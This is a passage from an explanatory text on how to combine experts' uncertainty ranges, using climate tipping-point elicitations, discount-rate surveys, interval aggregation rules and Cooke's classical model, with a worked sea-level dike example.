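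A third of the intervals covered at least half of the range from 0 to 1. The share was 38% among the "core" experts, broadly those who rated their own expertise on an event most highly, so specialists were no more willing to give narrow intervals. The intervals also varied widely between experts, but they were still informative. With one exception, every expert gave higher bounds for greater warming. For warming above 4°C, most experts gave each of the five events a lower bound of at least 0.1, and at least 0.5 for Greenland and the Amazon.

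### Pooling when nobody knows the weights

Kriegler and colleagues pooled the core experts' intervals with a linear pool, which takes separate weighted averages of the lower and upper bounds. They found it the most robust to outliers of the rules they tried. They had no record of the experts' past accuracy to set the weights, and they doubted that equal weights properly express ignorance about who is right. They therefore also let the weights vary by up to 50% or 100% around equality, and recorded the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound that resulted.

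Take three invented experts who answer 0 to 0.2, 0.1 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 0.9. With equal weights, the pooled interval is 0.20 to 0.57. If each weight can vary by 50%, it can be anything from 1/6 to 1/2, provided that the three add up to 1. The lowest lower bound gives the most sceptical expert the most weight:

1/2 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.1 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.12

The same reasoning in the other direction gives an upper bound of 0.68. If the weights can vary by 100%, from 0 to 2/3, the interval widens to between 0.03 and 0.80. In a larger panel, allowing 100% variation makes the lower end of the interval the average of the lower half of the experts' lower bounds, and the upper end the average of the upper half of their upper bounds.

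The researchers then worked out the probability of triggering at least one of the five events, allowing for the experts' views on how one event would change the chance of another. Their lower bounds were:

| Warming relative to 2000 | Equal weights | Weights varying by up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 to 4°C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Above 4°C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Almost all the upper bounds were close to 1, so only the lower bounds are informative. The figure of 0.56 is a lower bound on the probability, not an estimate of it, and it holds even when the weights favour the most sceptical experts on every event. For medium warming, uncertainty about the weights alone reduces the lower bound by more than half.

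These lower bounds are still well above the probabilities of catastrophe in economic models of the time. Kriegler and colleagues cite one model in which 6°C of warming has a 0.068 probability of causing the loss of a quarter of world output. The comparison is loose, because nobody knows how much economic damage the five events would do, but it supports their main conclusion that wide disagreement about an event does not make it improbable.

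The published lower bounds for the pool are conservative about how experts are weighted, but they leave out the experts who refused to give a probability. On the Atlantic circulation, 16 experts gave intervals and four thought a probability inappropriate. If the 16 intervals had an average lower bound of 0.30, counting each refusal as an interval from 0 to 1 would reduce the average to 0.24.

### What newer assessments have changed

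The list of possible tipping events has changed, and their estimated thresholds have fallen. In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence since 2008 and identified 16 parts of the climate system that could tip. They cite arguments that El Niño should not count as one. They judge that six tipping points, including the collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, become likely between 1.5 and 2°C of warming.

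Those temperatures are measured from pre-industrial times. They correspond to roughly 0.9 to 1.4°C above 2000 by the conversion that Kriegler and colleagues use, which is well inside the lowest corridor. The newer work therefore raises concern at levels of warming where the older study's cautious floor was zero. It does not replace the older study's method, though, because Armstrong McKay and colleagues combined published results with their own judgement. They call for a new expert elicitation.

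Coral reefs were not among the five events, but Potsdam Institute's *Bleaching, Melting, Slowing* (2025) reports the conclusion of 160 scientists that widespread reef die-off is the first climate tipping point the world has reached. Most of the interactions that Kriegler's experts identified made further tipping more likely, but University of Hamburg's *Climate domino effect unlikely* (2025) reports a lower risk of chain reactions than earlier work did. The researchers still found a 50% chance that current policies would push nine of 16 systems past their tipping points.

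Newer research has not brought agreement on the Atlantic circulation (AMOC). In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. van Westen, Vanderborght and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial Risk of 21st Century AMOC Tipping even under Moderate Climate Change*, consider it more likely than not to tip this century on a middle emissions path, and *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) gives a 59% chance of collapse before 2050. Some of this gap may come from differing definitions. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) cites simulations in which up to 1,300 years pass between crossing the threshold and collapse, so an expert could think the crossing likely this century but the collapse very unlikely.

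### Questions, evidence and models

Experts' ranges can differ because the experts read the question differently. This is the easiest cause to fix, so it makes sense to look for it first. Kriegler and colleagues left experts to make their own assumptions about temperatures after 2200, and acknowledge that this affected answers about ice sheets, which respond over many centuries. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* reports that experts in another elicitation, on flame retardants, complained that they might have misread questions and that the form had no box for "I don't know". They could tick only "very low confidence", and they considered the distinction between the two very important.

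To fix this, the analyst can have each expert restate the question, then correct the wording and ask again. Kriegler and colleagues changed their definition of the El Niño event late in the study and let participants revise their answers. One expert had given probabilities only for the old definition, so the researchers left that answer out. In the dike example, the analyst should ask A and C which emissions they assumed before looking for any deeper disagreement.

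Experts may also have seen different evidence. Kriegler and colleagues suggest that their experts' high upper probabilities for West Antarctica may reflect recent observations of ice shelves breaking up, which scientists in an earlier survey had not seen. Experience can also make experts' views diverge. In the model in *Experts learn to disagree*, people's decisions determine what feedback they get. For example, an engineer who always rejects a certain design never finds out whether it would have worked.

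When experts' ranges may differ because some experts lack evidence that others have, the analyst should circulate the evidence and let each expert revise alone. If the ranges stay apart, missing evidence was probably not the main cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 exercise in which 22 forecasters and specialists disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity, and their estimates stayed apart after they had discussed it. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued that if they had disagreed for lack of information, so much exposure to new arguments would have changed their minds more.

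Some experts have the same evidence but use different models of the system. Two of Kriegler's experts based their El Niño answers on comparisons of many climate models, which showed no consistent trend. Others relied on the few models that best reproduce the tropical Pacific, some of which show more persistent El Niño conditions in a warmer world. The choice affected other answers, because drying in the Amazon depends partly on El Niño. The one expert who considered persistent El Niño conditions a remote possibility also differed from the group on the Amazon.

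An analyst should keep rival models apart for as long as possible. Sahlin, Helle and Perepolkin (2020), in *This Is What We Don't Know*, describe a way to do this in environmental risk assessment. The analyst builds a separate version of the analysis for each model structure, uses probabilities inside each version where experts can supply them, and reports the results side by side. Suppose A believes the Antarctic ice will retreat slowly and C believes it could retreat fast. The dike that copes with a rise of 1.2 metres is adequate under A's model but can fail under C's, so the council learns that its decision depends on how fast the ice retreats. Averaging the two experts' upper bounds gives 1.55 metres, which neither expert's model supports. But the number of versions grows quickly when experts disagree about several parts of the system.

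### Habits, selection and interests

Two experts with the same beliefs can give different ranges because one is bolder. The wording of the questions also affects the ranges. Lam and Majszak report that, to widen the intervals, Kriegler's questionnaire had experts imagine a colleague 20 years in the future who would judge their work. Some of the intervals' width may come from this instruction, so the share of intervals that covered half the scale does not measure ignorance alone.

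The analyst can use the betting interpretation to check whether a range matches the expert's beliefs. A's 90% range implies about a 5% chance that the sea will rise by more than 0.9 metres, so A should be willing to sell, for a little over £5, a ticket that pays £100 if that happens. If A would refuse even £20, the range is too narrow for A's own beliefs, and the analyst should ask for a new one. This check cannot show whether those beliefs are sound. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, by Wright, Bolger and Rowe, concludes that poor probability judgements are common where experts lack relevant data and feedback on past judgements, which is the case for most questions about 2100.

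The choice of experts also affects the ranges. Kriegler and colleagues relied on volunteers and acknowledge that scientists who worry about tipping points may have been keener to take part. They argue that the participants' widely varying answers do not suggest an overly uniform group, but answers can vary widely and still lean towards concern. They also published the participants' names and affiliations, which lets readers judge the selection.

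Financial interests should also be disclosed. If B works for a firm that builds dikes, the town should know, although the connection does not prove that B's range is wrong. The analyst can also repeat the analysis, leaving out one expert at a time. Without C, disagreement still makes up about 36% of the total variance, almost the same as before, so the analyst could not have learned from the variance measure how much the town's worst case depends on C.

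### Values presented as facts

Suppose C admits choosing 2.2 metres because a flooded town is worse than an expensive dike. That may justify a higher dike, but it isn't evidence about the sea level. The analyst should ask C again for a range that reflects only what C believes will happen, and leave the safety margin to the council.

In economics the two are harder to separate. A social discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a government marks down future costs and benefits. Small differences in the rate have large effects over long periods. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, point out that £1 in 100 years is worth about fifty times as much today at a rate of 1% as at 5%. They re-examined Martin Weitzman's 2001 survey, in which 2,160 economists said what rate governments should use for projects to counter climate change. The answers ranged from −3% to 27%.

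Freeman and Groom noticed that economists could have read the question in two ways. Some may have given an ethical view of how much the welfare of future generations should count, while others may have forecast market interest rates. The right way to combine the answers depends on which they did.

For ethical views, Weitzman's method averages the present values that the different rates imply, and then finds the single rate *R* that would give the same result:

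e^(−*HR*) = average of e^(−*Hr*)

Here *H* is the number of years ahead and *r* is each economist's rate. If one economist favours 1% and another favours 7%, £1 received in 100 years is worth about 37p today at the first rate and a tenth of a penny at the second. The average is about 18p, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%. The combined rate is 4% over one year and 1.2% over 400 years. The lower rate has more influence over longer periods because the higher rate reduces the present value of distant money to almost nothing. Surveying more economists would give a better picture of this moral disagreement but would not reduce it.

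Forecasts behave differently, because there is one true future rate and each new forecast carries some information about it. If the forecasts are unbiased and independent, the combined rate is

*R* = average *r* − *σ*²*H*/(2*n*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the forecasts and *n* is their number. Dividing by *n* makes the decline shrink as the panel grows. With 2,160 independent forecasts spread as widely as Weitzman's answers, the rate falls by less than 0.01 percentage points even over 400 years. Economists read the same journals, so their errors surely overlap. Freeman and Groom therefore also tried treating the whole survey as equivalent to only 12 independent forecasts. The 400-year rate was then still 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method.

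This changes the value of cutting emissions by a factor of three. The same individual answers give an estimated damage from an extra ton of carbon of $15.93 if they are treated as ethical views and combined as Weitzman proposed, and $5.35 if they are treated as forecasts that together carry as much information as 12 independent ones.

Even for ethical views, Weitzman's formula is only one option. Freeman and Groom cite Geoffrey Heal's point that majority voting would select the median rate, which need not decline over time. So the choice of formula is partly political. Lam and Majszak make a similar point about tipping points. They argue that climate scientists can judge whether an ice sheet will collapse, but that which changes matter enough to society is an ethical question outside scientists' expertise and should be open to public debate.

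An analyst can avoid much of the difficulty by asking about facts and values separately. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked experts about each component of the discount rate. Their answers varied especially on pure time preference, which is how much less a benefit counts merely because it comes later (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?*, 2018). The most common answer was zero and the mean was 1.1%. A government can use experts' forecasts of economic growth and interest rates, and leave time preference to ministers or parliament. Weitzman's respondents gave only one number each, so an analyst who uses their answers cannot divide them this way and should report both carbon prices.

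## Combining ranges by formula

After an analyst has looked into why experts' ranges differ, several ranges may still remain for each parameter. Ten parameters with three ranges each make 59,049 combinations to run, so analysts often reduce each set of ranges to one. Mathematical aggregation does this with a formula and does not require the experts to agree. The result depends heavily on which formula is used. For the same three dike experts, the standard rules produce upper bounds from 0.9 to 2.2 metres.

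### Rules for the endpoints

The simplest rules use only the experts' lower and upper bounds. The envelope runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. The intersection contains only the values that every expert includes, so it runs from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound. An analyst can also take the mean of the lower bounds and the mean of the upper bounds, or the two medians.

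The table shows the results of these rules for experts A (0.3 to 0.9 metres), B (0.5 to 1.4) and C (0.4 to 2.2). It also shows the results with a more extreme range from C, and with a very confident fourth expert.

| Rule | A, B and C (m) | With C's upper bound at 4.0 (m) | With a fourth expert at 0.60 to 0.65 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.3 to 2.2 | 0.3 to 4.0 | 0.3 to 2.2 |
| Intersection | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.60 to 0.65 |
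| Mean of endpoints | 0.4 to 1.5 | 0.4 to 2.1 | 0.45 to 1.29 |
| Median of endpoints | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.45 to 1.15 |

The envelope contains the true value whenever at least one expert's range does, but a single expert can set the bound. If C says 4 metres, the envelope extends to 4 metres even if A and B give lower figures. Adding experts can widen the envelope but never narrow it, so with a large panel it often becomes too wide to be useful.

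The intersection contains the true value only if every expert's range does. Adding experts can never widen it, and one overconfident expert can reduce it to 5 cm. It is therefore reasonable for describing common ground but poor for setting a safety limit.

If three experts' errors are independent and their 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, all three ranges will contain it 73% of the time, and at least one will 99.9% of the time. If the ranges contain the truth only half the time, as McKenzie and colleagues found to be typical, the figures are 12.5% and 87.5%. So for a small panel of overconfident experts, the envelope may be close to the 90% range that the town wanted. Real experts share some of their mistakes, so the envelope will contain the truth less often than these figures imply, and the intersection more often.

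Taking the mean treats the experts as equally credible and relies on their errors cancelling. Errors cancel when some experts are too high and others too low, but if all are too low, the mean keeps their average error. An extreme expert moves the mean less in a larger panel. C's extra 1.8 metres adds 0.6 metres to the upper bound here, but would add 0.06 metres in a panel of thirty. The mean becomes more stable as more experts join, but its width is always the average of the experts' widths, so a large panel can improve the centre of the range without making it wider.

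The median depends on how many experts' bounds lie above or below it, not on how far away they are. C could say 4 metres or 40 and the upper bound would stay at 1.4. The median can also be calculated with expert D included, who refused to give an upper bound. If the analyst treats D's bound as infinite, the median rises from 1.4 to 1.8 metres, whereas the mean and the envelope have no upper bound. But if C is the only expert who has thought seriously about the collapse of an ice sheet, an analyst who uses the median disregards the most important answer on the panel.

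Trimming is a compromise in which the analyst drops the most extreme bounds and averages the rest. It assumes that extreme answers are probably mistakes, and sometimes they clearly are. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng show 26 teams' forecasts of weekly Covid deaths in the United States. Of these, 25 stay below about 100,000 and one extends into the millions. They suggest software errors as one possible cause of such outliers. A formula can't distinguish a software error from a well-founded warning, so the analyst should read the expert's reasons before dropping a bound.

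With three experts, dropping the highest and lowest of each bound leaves the median. Larger panels allow other kinds of trimming, and Park and Budescu (2015) tried several in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*. Symmetric trimming drops the top and bottom 10% or 25% of both the lower bounds and the upper bounds. Asymmetric trimming drops only the lowest lower bounds and the highest upper bounds, which always makes the range narrower than the plain mean would give. They also proposed a quartile rule, which takes the lower quartile of the lower bounds and the upper quartile of the upper bounds. It works like an envelope that ignores the widest quarter of answers at each end, and it needs at least four experts.

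### Ranges that do not overlap

Suppose one expert says 0.3 to 0.5 metres and another says 1.5 to 1.9. The intersection is empty. Averaging the endpoints gives 0.9 to 1.2 metres, which lies entirely outside both experts' ranges. The median gives the same result when there are only two experts. The envelope, 0.3 to 1.9 metres, includes every value that either expert considers plausible, but more than half of it is a gap that both reject.

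The check for overlap is easy to automate, because the ranges share some values only if the highest lower bound is below the lowest upper bound. Rickard, Dembski and Rickards (2025), in *An Interval Type-2 Version of Bayes' Theorem*, use this check when they convert experts' ranges into a fuzzy set, in which each value belongs to the set to a degree between 0 and 1. Values inside every expert's range get full membership. If there are none, the set has a single peak instead of a flat top. Either way, the set never extends beyond the experts' most extreme bounds. Rickard and colleagues illustrate the method only with invented experts. A single peak also seems a poor description of a panel split into two camps.

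An analyst who cannot find out why the ranges fail to overlap should report two ranges, since any single range will hide the split.

### Two ways to average distributions

If the experts supply whole distributions, or the analyst fits them, there are two common ways to average them. Let *F*ᵢ(*x*) be the probability that expert *i* gives to a rise of at most *x*. The linear opinion pool averages these probabilities at each value of *x*:

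*F*(*x*) = [*F*₁(*x*) + … + *F*ₙ(*x*)] / *n*

Quantile averaging starts from the probability instead. Let *Q*ᵢ(*p*) be the rise that, according to expert *i*, the sea has probability *p* of not exceeding. The combined quantile is

*Q*(*p*) = [*Q*₁(*p*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*p*)] / *n*

On a graph with sea-level rise along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side, the pool averages the experts' curves vertically, and quantile averaging does so horizontally. The ends of a 90% range are normally the 5th and 95th percentiles, so a town that averages the endpoints is already averaging quantiles, perhaps without realising it. (Kriegler and colleagues also averaged endpoints, but theirs were probabilities of an event, which makes their method a linear pool.)

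The two methods can give very different answers. If two experts have bell-shaped beliefs, with 90% ranges of 0.5 to 0.9 metres and 1.3 to 1.7 metres, averaging their quantiles gives a 90% range of 0.9 to 1.3 metres. This is no wider than either expert's own range and exactly fills the gap between the two.

The upper end of the pool's 90% range is the rise that has a 5% chance of being exceeded, averaged over the two experts. The first expert thinks a rise above 1.3 metres practically impossible, so the upper end is the value that the second gives a 10% chance of being exceeded, which is 1.66 metres. By the same reasoning, the lower end is 0.54 metres. The pool's range is 1.1 metres wide and the quantile average's is 0.4, although both are centred on 1.1 metres. Under the pool, the quantile average's range of 0.9 to 1.3 metres has a probability of only 5%.

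The general result is an inequality that Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, derives:

variance of the pool ≥ average of the experts' own variances ≥ variance of the quantile average

The pool's variance is the experts' average variance plus the variance of their means, as described earlier. Quantile averaging leaves out the variance of the means, so the width of its range does not depend on how far apart the experts are. If the second expert above had said 11.3 to 11.7 metres, the combined range would still be 0.4 metres wide. Quantile averaging also loses some variance when the experts' distributions differ in width or shape.

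For the three dike experts, again with bell-shaped beliefs, the three variances are 0.218, 0.136 and 0.112. The quantile average has a 90% range of 0.4 to 1.5 metres, the same as the mean of the endpoints, while the pool's 90% range is about 0.36 to 1.87 metres. Under the pool, the probability of the range given by each endpoint rule is about 95% for the envelope, 80% for the mean, 77% for the median and 40% for the intersection. An analyst who calls any of these "the experts' 90% range" is therefore misleading the council.

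### The dispute over quantile averaging

In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) argue for averaging quantiles, which gives the narrower range. They prove that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. This is an advantage if the experts are individually well calibrated, because averaging their probabilities then makes the combined range too wide. They also argue that even when the probability average is overconfident, the shape of the quantile average can still make it the better forecast. They compared the two methods on US forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

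Cooke's objection is mainly empirical. He used 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 questions from their fields with known answers, as well as the questions of interest. For each study he tested whether the true answers fell between the combined percentiles about as often as they should. At the 5% significance level, the quantile average failed in 28 studies and the equal-weight pool in two. At the much stricter 0.1% level, the quantile average still failed in 15 and the pool in one.

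The pool's two failures in 49 are about what chance would produce if it were perfectly calibrated. This does not prove that it is, because most of the studies had fewer than 15 test questions and could detect only serious errors. That limitation makes the quantile average's 28 failures more striking. Its medians were also less accurate, with a typical relative error (geometric mean) of 0.63, compared with 0.43 for the pool.

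Quantile averaging scored higher than the pool on the accuracy test in 11 of the 49 studies, and by Cooke's measure its distributions were about twice as informative, because they were narrower. But an analyst can't tell in advance when the narrow range is safe. In one study, labelled IQearn, the quantile average passed the accuracy test easily. In another, of oil, it failed so badly that chance would produce such a result about twice in ten billion tries, while the pool passed comfortably. The experts in both studies gave ranges that failed to overlap and were about equally informative, but the studies differed in where the true values turned out to lie.

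Much of the disagreement depends on how accurate the individual experts are. The argument that pooling adds unnecessary width is strongest for well-calibrated experts, but only 140 of Cooke's 530 experts (26%) passed the accuracy test individually. If most experts are overconfident, the pool's extra width helps correct the error. Overconfidence seems the safer assumption for a parameter like sea-level rise, on which experts get little feedback, so the town should prefer the pool.

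Cooke recommends quantile averaging for one task, interpolating between two quantities assessed by the same expert. No disagreement is lost, because both ranges come from one person. Suppose that an expert has given ranges for how far a plume of pollution spreads sideways at 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, and the analyst needs a range for 15. Uncertainty grows with distance, but pooling the two distributions can give more uncertainty at 15 kilometres than at 20. Averaging the quantiles gives an amount in between. Similarly, the town could average one expert's quantiles for 2090 and 2110 to get a range for 2100.

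Official forecasters have used both methods. The UK government's *Combining Forecasts* describes fitting a normal distribution to each forecast and combining the distributions in an equally weighted linear pool, although it says weights based on past performance are preferable. The American COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many research teams, adopted quantile averaging.

Yu and colleagues used the Hub's data to compare the two methods at 23 probability levels in 52 places: the 50 states, Washington DC and the country as a whole. Neither was better throughout. In Utah, quantile averaging did better in both tails and the pool did better in the middle, and in Arkansas the reverse was true. They propose "radial averaging", which moves gradually from one method to the other across the distribution, and report that the results support it. The analyst needs past forecasts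 and outcomes to learn where to switch, and a town planning for 2100 has none, whereas the Hub had 84 weeks of them.

### Experiments on combining intervals

Most experts give ranges rather than distributions, so direct tests of the endpoint rules matter more in practice. Park and Budescu reanalysed earlier experiments by drawing random groups of different sizes, combining each group's ranges by several rules, and counting how often the combined range contained the true answer. They repeated the random grouping 100 times.

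Their first data set came from 33 traders at a German bank and 62 students, who gave 90% ranges for 20 quantities, such as the length of the Orinoco and the number of pharmacies in Germany. They were badly overconfident. Individual ranges contained the truth 33% of the time for general knowledge and 22% for economics and finance. In groups of up to 64, taking the mean or median of the endpoints raised these figures only slowly and never brought them close to 90%. The envelope reached 100%, but with ranges so wide that they were barely informative. The quartile rule did much better than the mean or the median, and gained most of its benefit with only four people.

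In the second data set, 25 students gave 80% ranges for 48 quantities, including car prices and film takings. Ranges combined by the mean or the median never contained the true value more than 65% of the time. With groups of eight, the quartile rule's ranges contained it 81.5% of the time, close to the 80% target.

The quartile rule was not the best choice for the third data set. These data came from Budescu and Du's investors, 63 business students whose 90% ranges for the prices of 40 stocks already had a hit rate of 82%. The quartile rule's hit rate exceeded 90% in groups of four or more, the envelope's reached 99.4% with eight people, and the median's came closest to 90%. Park and Budescu conclude that the quartile rule suits highly overconfident groups and the median suits groups that are nearly calibrated. For very small groups, they think the envelope may be the best choice, which would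 apply to a town with three experts.

Professionals forecasting in their own field showed a similar pattern. Park and Budescu describe an experiment from an early version of *Combining Interval Forecasts* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2017). In it, 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm gave 90% ranges for five quantities one, two and three months ahead. Taking the mean or median of up to 20 analysts' ranges still produced ranges that were too narrow. The envelope contained the true value nearly every time, but its midpoint moved further from that value as the group grew, while the midpoints from the other rules moved closer. A rule that first converts each range into a bell curve reduced overconfidence substantially without becoming underconfident as quickly as the envelope.

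The published paper also includes simulations, whose results closely match those from professionals. Gaba and colleagues conclude that the best rule depends on how overconfident the forecasters are and how strongly their errors are correlated. This fits the arithmetic for the envelope and the intersection, where ten experts who all rely on one ice-sheet model add much less than ten who work independently.

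In *Collective wisdom*, Lyon, Wintle and Burgman (2015) compared many rules in a meta-analysis and found that simple trimming, which removes outliers and then averages, gave the most accurate estimates. More complicated rules that used stated confidence or range width were no better. But as Park and Budescu point out, the study measured how far the middle of the combined range was from the truth, not how often the range contained the truth, which a dike builder needs to know. In Park and Budescu's first data set, symmetric trimming improved hit rates compared with the plain mean, but less than the quartile rule did.

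Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic about complicated rules. They weighted experts by signs of good judgement, such as the quality of their reasoning and their willingness to change their minds, and compared the resulting estimates on three data sets. Most of the rules beat the simple average and the median, but performed similarly to one another. Using sensible weights seems to matter more than exactly which ones are used.

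### Newer proposals

Several recent methods define the combined judgement as the one closest to all the experts. Koundouri, Papayiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty*, choose the point *z* that minimises

*w*₁*d*(*z*, *x*₁)² + … + *w*ₙ*d*(*z*, *x*ₙ)²

where *x*ᵢ is expert *i*'s opinion, *w*ᵢ is the expert's weight and *d* measures the distance between two opinions. Mathematicians call this point the Fréchet barycentre. An opinion can be a number, a distribution or a whole model, which makes the method attractive when experts disagree about more than one parameter.

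For plain numbers and the usual distance, the answer is the weighted mean. For distributions, it depends on *d*. If *d* measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other (the Wasserstein distance), the closest distribution is the quantile average. If *d* compares the heights of the cumulative curves, the closest distribution is the linear pool. The old dispute therefore becomes one about which distance to use, and it can't be resolved with the formula alone. Koundouri and colleagues illustrate their scheme with examples from environmental economics, including the choice of a discount rate. These show how a simulated group could converge, but not whether its answer would be accurate. Basili and Crudu (2021), in *Aggregation of Experts Opinions and the Assessment of Tipping Points*, apply another geometric centre, the Steiner point, to Kriegler's intervals and also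 find fairly large probabilities of tipping.

A second group of proposals adjusts ranges according to past reliability. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) takes a weighted mean of the judges' endpoints, with more weight for more reliable judges, and then corrects the width of the combined range. For each of a set of cases with known answers, the analyst records how far the true value lies outside the combined range, as a negative number if it lies inside. The analyst then moves both ends of every new range outward by the 90th percentile of these distances. For instance, if the true value was within 0.3 metres of the range in 90% of past cases, a range of 0.4 to 1.5 metres becomes 0.1 to 1.8.

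In theory this guarantees that at least 90% of new ranges contain the truth, if the new cases resemble the old ones. Liu tested the method on three AI language models that rated summaries and answers to reasoning problems, with human ratings as the truth. The results show little benefit from combining. On one set of reasoning problems, for example, the combined ranges from one technique contained the human rating only 74% of the time, well below the guaranteed 90% and the same as the average for the three models separately. The town also has no comparable past cases from which to calculate the correction.

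## Weighting experts by their tested accuracy

If the town knew which of its three dike experts gives reliable ranges, it could give that expert more weight. The classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in the 1980s, is a way to find out. The analyst asks each expert the question of interest and some test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The analyst then uses the experts' results on the test questions to set their weights in a linear pool. Analysts have applied the model to nuclear safety, food-borne disease, volcanoes and ice sheets.

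Test results seem to be a better basis for weighting experts than reputation. *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* (Cooke, 2014) reports that weights based on how often other scientists cite an expert performed about as well as equal weights, and worse than weights based on test results.

The experts answer every question by giving their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. For sea-level rise, a test question might be how much ice Greenland lost last year, asked before anyone has published the figure. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies, most with 8 to 16 test questions.

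### The calibration score

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the true answer has a 5% chance of falling in the lowest bin, a 45% chance for each of the middle two, and a 5% chance for the highest. The analyst counts how many true answers fall in each bin and calculates

*T* = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)]

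where *N* is the number of test questions, the *s* values are the shares of true answers in the four bins, and the *p* values are the expected shares of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. An empty bin adds nothing. *T* is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as *T*.

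Suppose expert A answers ten test questions, and the four bins contain 3, 3, 2 and 2 of the true answers, so half of them are outside A's 90% ranges. The sum in the brackets is 0.538 − 0.122 − 0.162 + 0.277 = 0.531, so *T* is 10.6 and the score is about 0.014. For expert C, the bins contain 0, 5, 5 and 0 of the true answers, so *T* is 2.1 and the score is about 0.55.

The score is a p-value. If A were perfectly calibrated, chance would produce a fit this bad or worse in about 1.4% of such tests. A high score means only that the test gave little evidence against the expert. A's score is not the probability that A's range for the sea level is right, and C's 0.55 doesn't mean that C is right 55% of the time. C's 90% ranges contained all ten answers, which might mean they are too wide, but ten questions are too few to tell.

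The score also depends on the number of questions, because more questions provide more evidence. If A had answered 20 questions and missed in the same proportions, the score would have been about 0.00009. Analysts therefore cannot directly compare scores from tests of different lengths. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, recommends using the smaller number of questions in the formula for both tests.

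P-values fall steeply as performance worsens. In a study of information security with 13 experts, the best expert's 90% ranges contained nine of ten answers and the worst expert's contained one. Cooke gives their scores as 0.314 and 0.00000005. With differences this large, one or two experts often get nearly all the weight.

The score also ignores how close an expert's median is to the truth. In an example from *Cooke's Classical Model* (de Nooy, 2025), two experts give almost identical ranges for ten questions. One expert's median is exactly right four times, but that expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because a true value equal to the median counts towards the bin below it.

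### From scores to weights

An expert could stay well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. The information score for a question is

*I* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

where the *r* values are the shares of the whole range of possible answers that the four bins cover. If an expert's probability is spread evenly over that range, *I* is zero. It rises as the expert concentrates probability in a smaller part.

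The weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off α:

*w* = *C* × *I* if *C* ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

*C* is the calibration score. The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 1. An expert can raise *I* by giving narrower ranges, but will miss more answers and so lower *C*. Cooke includes the cut-off, α, so that, in the long run, experts get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. The analyst can fix α at a conventional level such as 0.05, or try different values and keep the one whose pool scores best on the test questions.

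Analysts can use each expert's average information score over all the test questions, or the score for the question they are pooling. The second option, called item weights, is more common and lets experts reduce their influence on a question by giving a wider range.

### The model's own outer bounds

A's 95th percentile is 0.9 metres, so A gives a 5% chance of a larger rise without specifying how much larger. The model needs an endpoint, so the analyst takes the lowest and highest percentiles any expert gave and extends the range by 10% of its width at each end. For the dike, the range from 0.3 to 2.2 metres is 1.9 metres wide, so the outer bounds are 0.11 and 2.39 metres. For a test question, the range must also include the true answer. Within each bin, the model spreads the expert's probability evenly.

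The combined distribution therefore gives no probability to a rise above 2.39 metres, although no expert called that impossible. A's highest bin now runs from 0.9 to 2.39 metres, which puts A's 99th percentile at 2.09 metres. Without C on the panel, it would have been 1.39 metres, so A's extreme values depend more on C's answers than on A's own.

The outer bounds also affect the weights. The table assumes that each expert's median is at the midpoint of the range, and that B's test answers fell 2, 4, 3 and 1 across the four quantile intervals. It uses item weights with no cut-off.

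| Expert | Calibration score | Information score with 10% widening | Weight with 10% widening | Weight with 20% widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.014 | 0.95 | 6% | 5% |
| B | 0.31 | 0.57 | 82% | 70% |
| C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 12% | 25% |

C is the best calibrated of the three but gets little weight, because C's range covers most of the span and so counts as almost uninformative. Widening the span by 20% instead of 10% doubles C's weight and raises the pool's 95th percentile from 1.85 to 2.03 metres. The experts' answers have not changed, yet the town's upper bound has moved by nearly 20 cm. With equal weights and 10% widening, it would be 2.06 metres. (The earlier figure of 1.87 for an equal-weight pool assumed bell-shaped beliefs.)

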